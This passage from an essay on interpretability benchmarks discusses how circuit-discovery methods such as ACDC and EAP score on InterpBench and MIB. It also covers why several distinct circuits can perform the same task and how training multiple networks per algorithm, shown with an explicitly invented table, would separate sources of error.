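Small gradients can change a ranking only if they shrink unevenly, since dividing every score by a thousand leaves the order the same. For example, an important edge may sit on a flat part of the curve, like the edge with *z* = 3 above, while a minor edge does not. The network's confidence similarly affects how much each input contributes to the average score. With cross-entropy, which Gupta and colleagues used in EAP for categorical tasks, the gradient at the correct answer's logit is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is that answer's probability. An input with *p* = 0.9 therefore counts a hundred times as much as one with *p*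 = 0.999, and the average reflects the few inputs on which the network is least sure.

EAP-IG partly avoids flat regions and did well, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. To test the explanation directly, one could rank edges by the difference between two logits, which doesn't flatten as the network becomes confident, or repeat the comparison on networks saved earlier in training.

Size and organisation are larger differences. The networks have few layers and mostly perform one task each, and SIIT concentrates the task in the assigned parts. In InterpBench's network for indirect object identification, replacing a part of the circuit changed the answer in 48% to 100% of cases, compared with an average of 2.8% for the published circuit in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-2's circuit is more spread out or has more redundancy. ACDC also did worse on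 SIIT networks than on compiled ones, with an equal or lower AUROC in all but five cases. This suggests that training removed some of the shortcuts, though it did not add GPT-2's redundancy.

### Does failure here predict failure on large models?

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that can't find accurate circuits in such small networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require success on the benchmark to carry over to those models.

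MIB's results contradict this claim as a general rule. Exact patching failed on the known circuit but produced the most faithful circuits of any method on GPT-2. EAP came last in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, yet its circuits on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 were almost perfectly faithful for indirect object identification and arithmetic. None of these models is at the frontier. A faithful circuit may still contain the wrong edges, but the claim is about faithful results.

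The rule would hold if generated networks were easier in every respect. They are easier in that they have fewer edges, one task and little redundancy, but they may be harder for a method that relies on gradients. EAP's scores suggest that the setup matters too. EAP did poorly in the 2024 comparison, reached 0.73 on MIB's known circuit, slightly ahead of one form of EAP-IG, and had a median of 0.96 in the 2026 rerun. A failure that disappears with a different loss or ranking method is better evidence about the setup than about how well the method will work on large models. If the failure persists through such changes, the worst-case argument is much stronger.

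### When different circuits do the same job

Scoring a method against one known circuit assumes that there is only one to find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on ordinary language models by changing the inputs while keeping the task fixed. In the copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C, and must produce D. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens by frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

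The circuits were less specialised than they looked. Those for rare tokens were systematically larger, and each band had edges of its own, but these edges also improved performance on other bands. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Interchange interventions between bands indicated that the internal representations were interchangeable too. Even within one band, repeated runs returned different edges that served the same function. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement supported the same conclusion.

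Finding no difference is informative only if the tests could have found one. To check their finding about real networks, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory when given another. Direct ablations in six trained networks confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the tests used on the real networks then detected this difference. For the copying task itself, the tests could have missed accuracy advantages below 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and specialisation by token position or within a component.

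Many studies evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of any component in it, instead of only the edges the method selected. The extra edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

The finding suggests that InterpBench scores may overstate how well methods work, because SIIT removes many alternative routes to the output and so leaves ACDC less freedom to return a different circuit that works. On a Pythia model, ACDC could return any of several working circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a method several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. Researchers could try this on known circuits to see whether the stable edges are correct.

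### What several networks per algorithm would add

When each circuit has only one network, nobody can tell whether a low score, such as ACDC's on Case 33, comes from the network's algorithm or its particular weights. Repeating the run on the same network doesn't settle this. In the CircuitLasso study, the three trials per network differed only in the random seed and the sampled prompts, and the number of errors did not vary for 11 of the 16 networks.

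Several networks per algorithm can separate the causes. The AUROCs in this table are invented to show how:

| Method and algorithm (invented data) | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, counting | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| X, sorting | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| X, removing duplicates | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Y, counting | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
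| Y, sorting | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Y, removing duplicates | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Methods X and Y both average 0.85, but Method X scores poorly on sorting, whatever the network's weights. Its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.01 between networks that implement the same algorithm and about 0.13 between algorithms. Method Y has the same average score on every algorithm, but its scores vary by about 0.16 between networks that implement the same algorithm.

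A benchmark with only the first column would not have shown this. Y would have appeared better than X, with an average of 0.89 against 0.85, and weak only at removing duplicates. With only the second column, X would have led by 0.85 to 0.80. Someone who wants to improve X should study how networks sort, and users of Y should not trust its result on any single network.

Repetition has a price. If scores vary with standard deviation σ_A between algorithms and σ_N between networks with the same algorithm, the average over *A* algorithms with *k* networks each has a standard error of

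√(σ_A²/*A* + σ_N²/(*Ak*)).

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between algorithms and a standard deviation σ_N, also 0.1, between networks that implement the same algorithm. If there is time to train 12 networks, using 12 algorithms once each gives a standard error of 0.041, six algorithms twice each gives 0.050, and three algorithms four times each gives 0.065. The best way to rank methods by their average score is therefore to use as many algorithms as possible, as InterpBench does. Training two networks per algorithm is only slightly less accurate and also provides an estimate of σ_N.

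Researchers could start with the 56 InterpBench networks that fall into eight groups, each sharing one circuit. Networks in a group compute different functions, so differences in their scores could come from the functions as well as the weights. A small spread within a group would still be good evidence that a method doesn't depend on particular weights. For Case 33, researchers could train ten new networks. If ACDC lost to edge-level probing on all ten, chance would be an unlikely explanation (about 1 in 1,000 if each method were equally likely to win).

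Scoring each network against its own answer key also avoids comparing circuits between networks, which is hard to do well. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from transformers trained to predict steps of logical proofs, some of them ordinary and others with most of their weights fixed at zero. The circuits of the two kinds overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than random ones would. The overlap was large when Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-ranked heads instead, but it fell sharply once they broke ties in the ranking at random. In a generated family, the alignment records which head performs which step in each member, so nobody has to match heads by number.

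The estimate of σ_N covers only the ways the networks in the family differ, so it leaves out the effect of depth if each step of the algorithm occurs in the same layer in every network.
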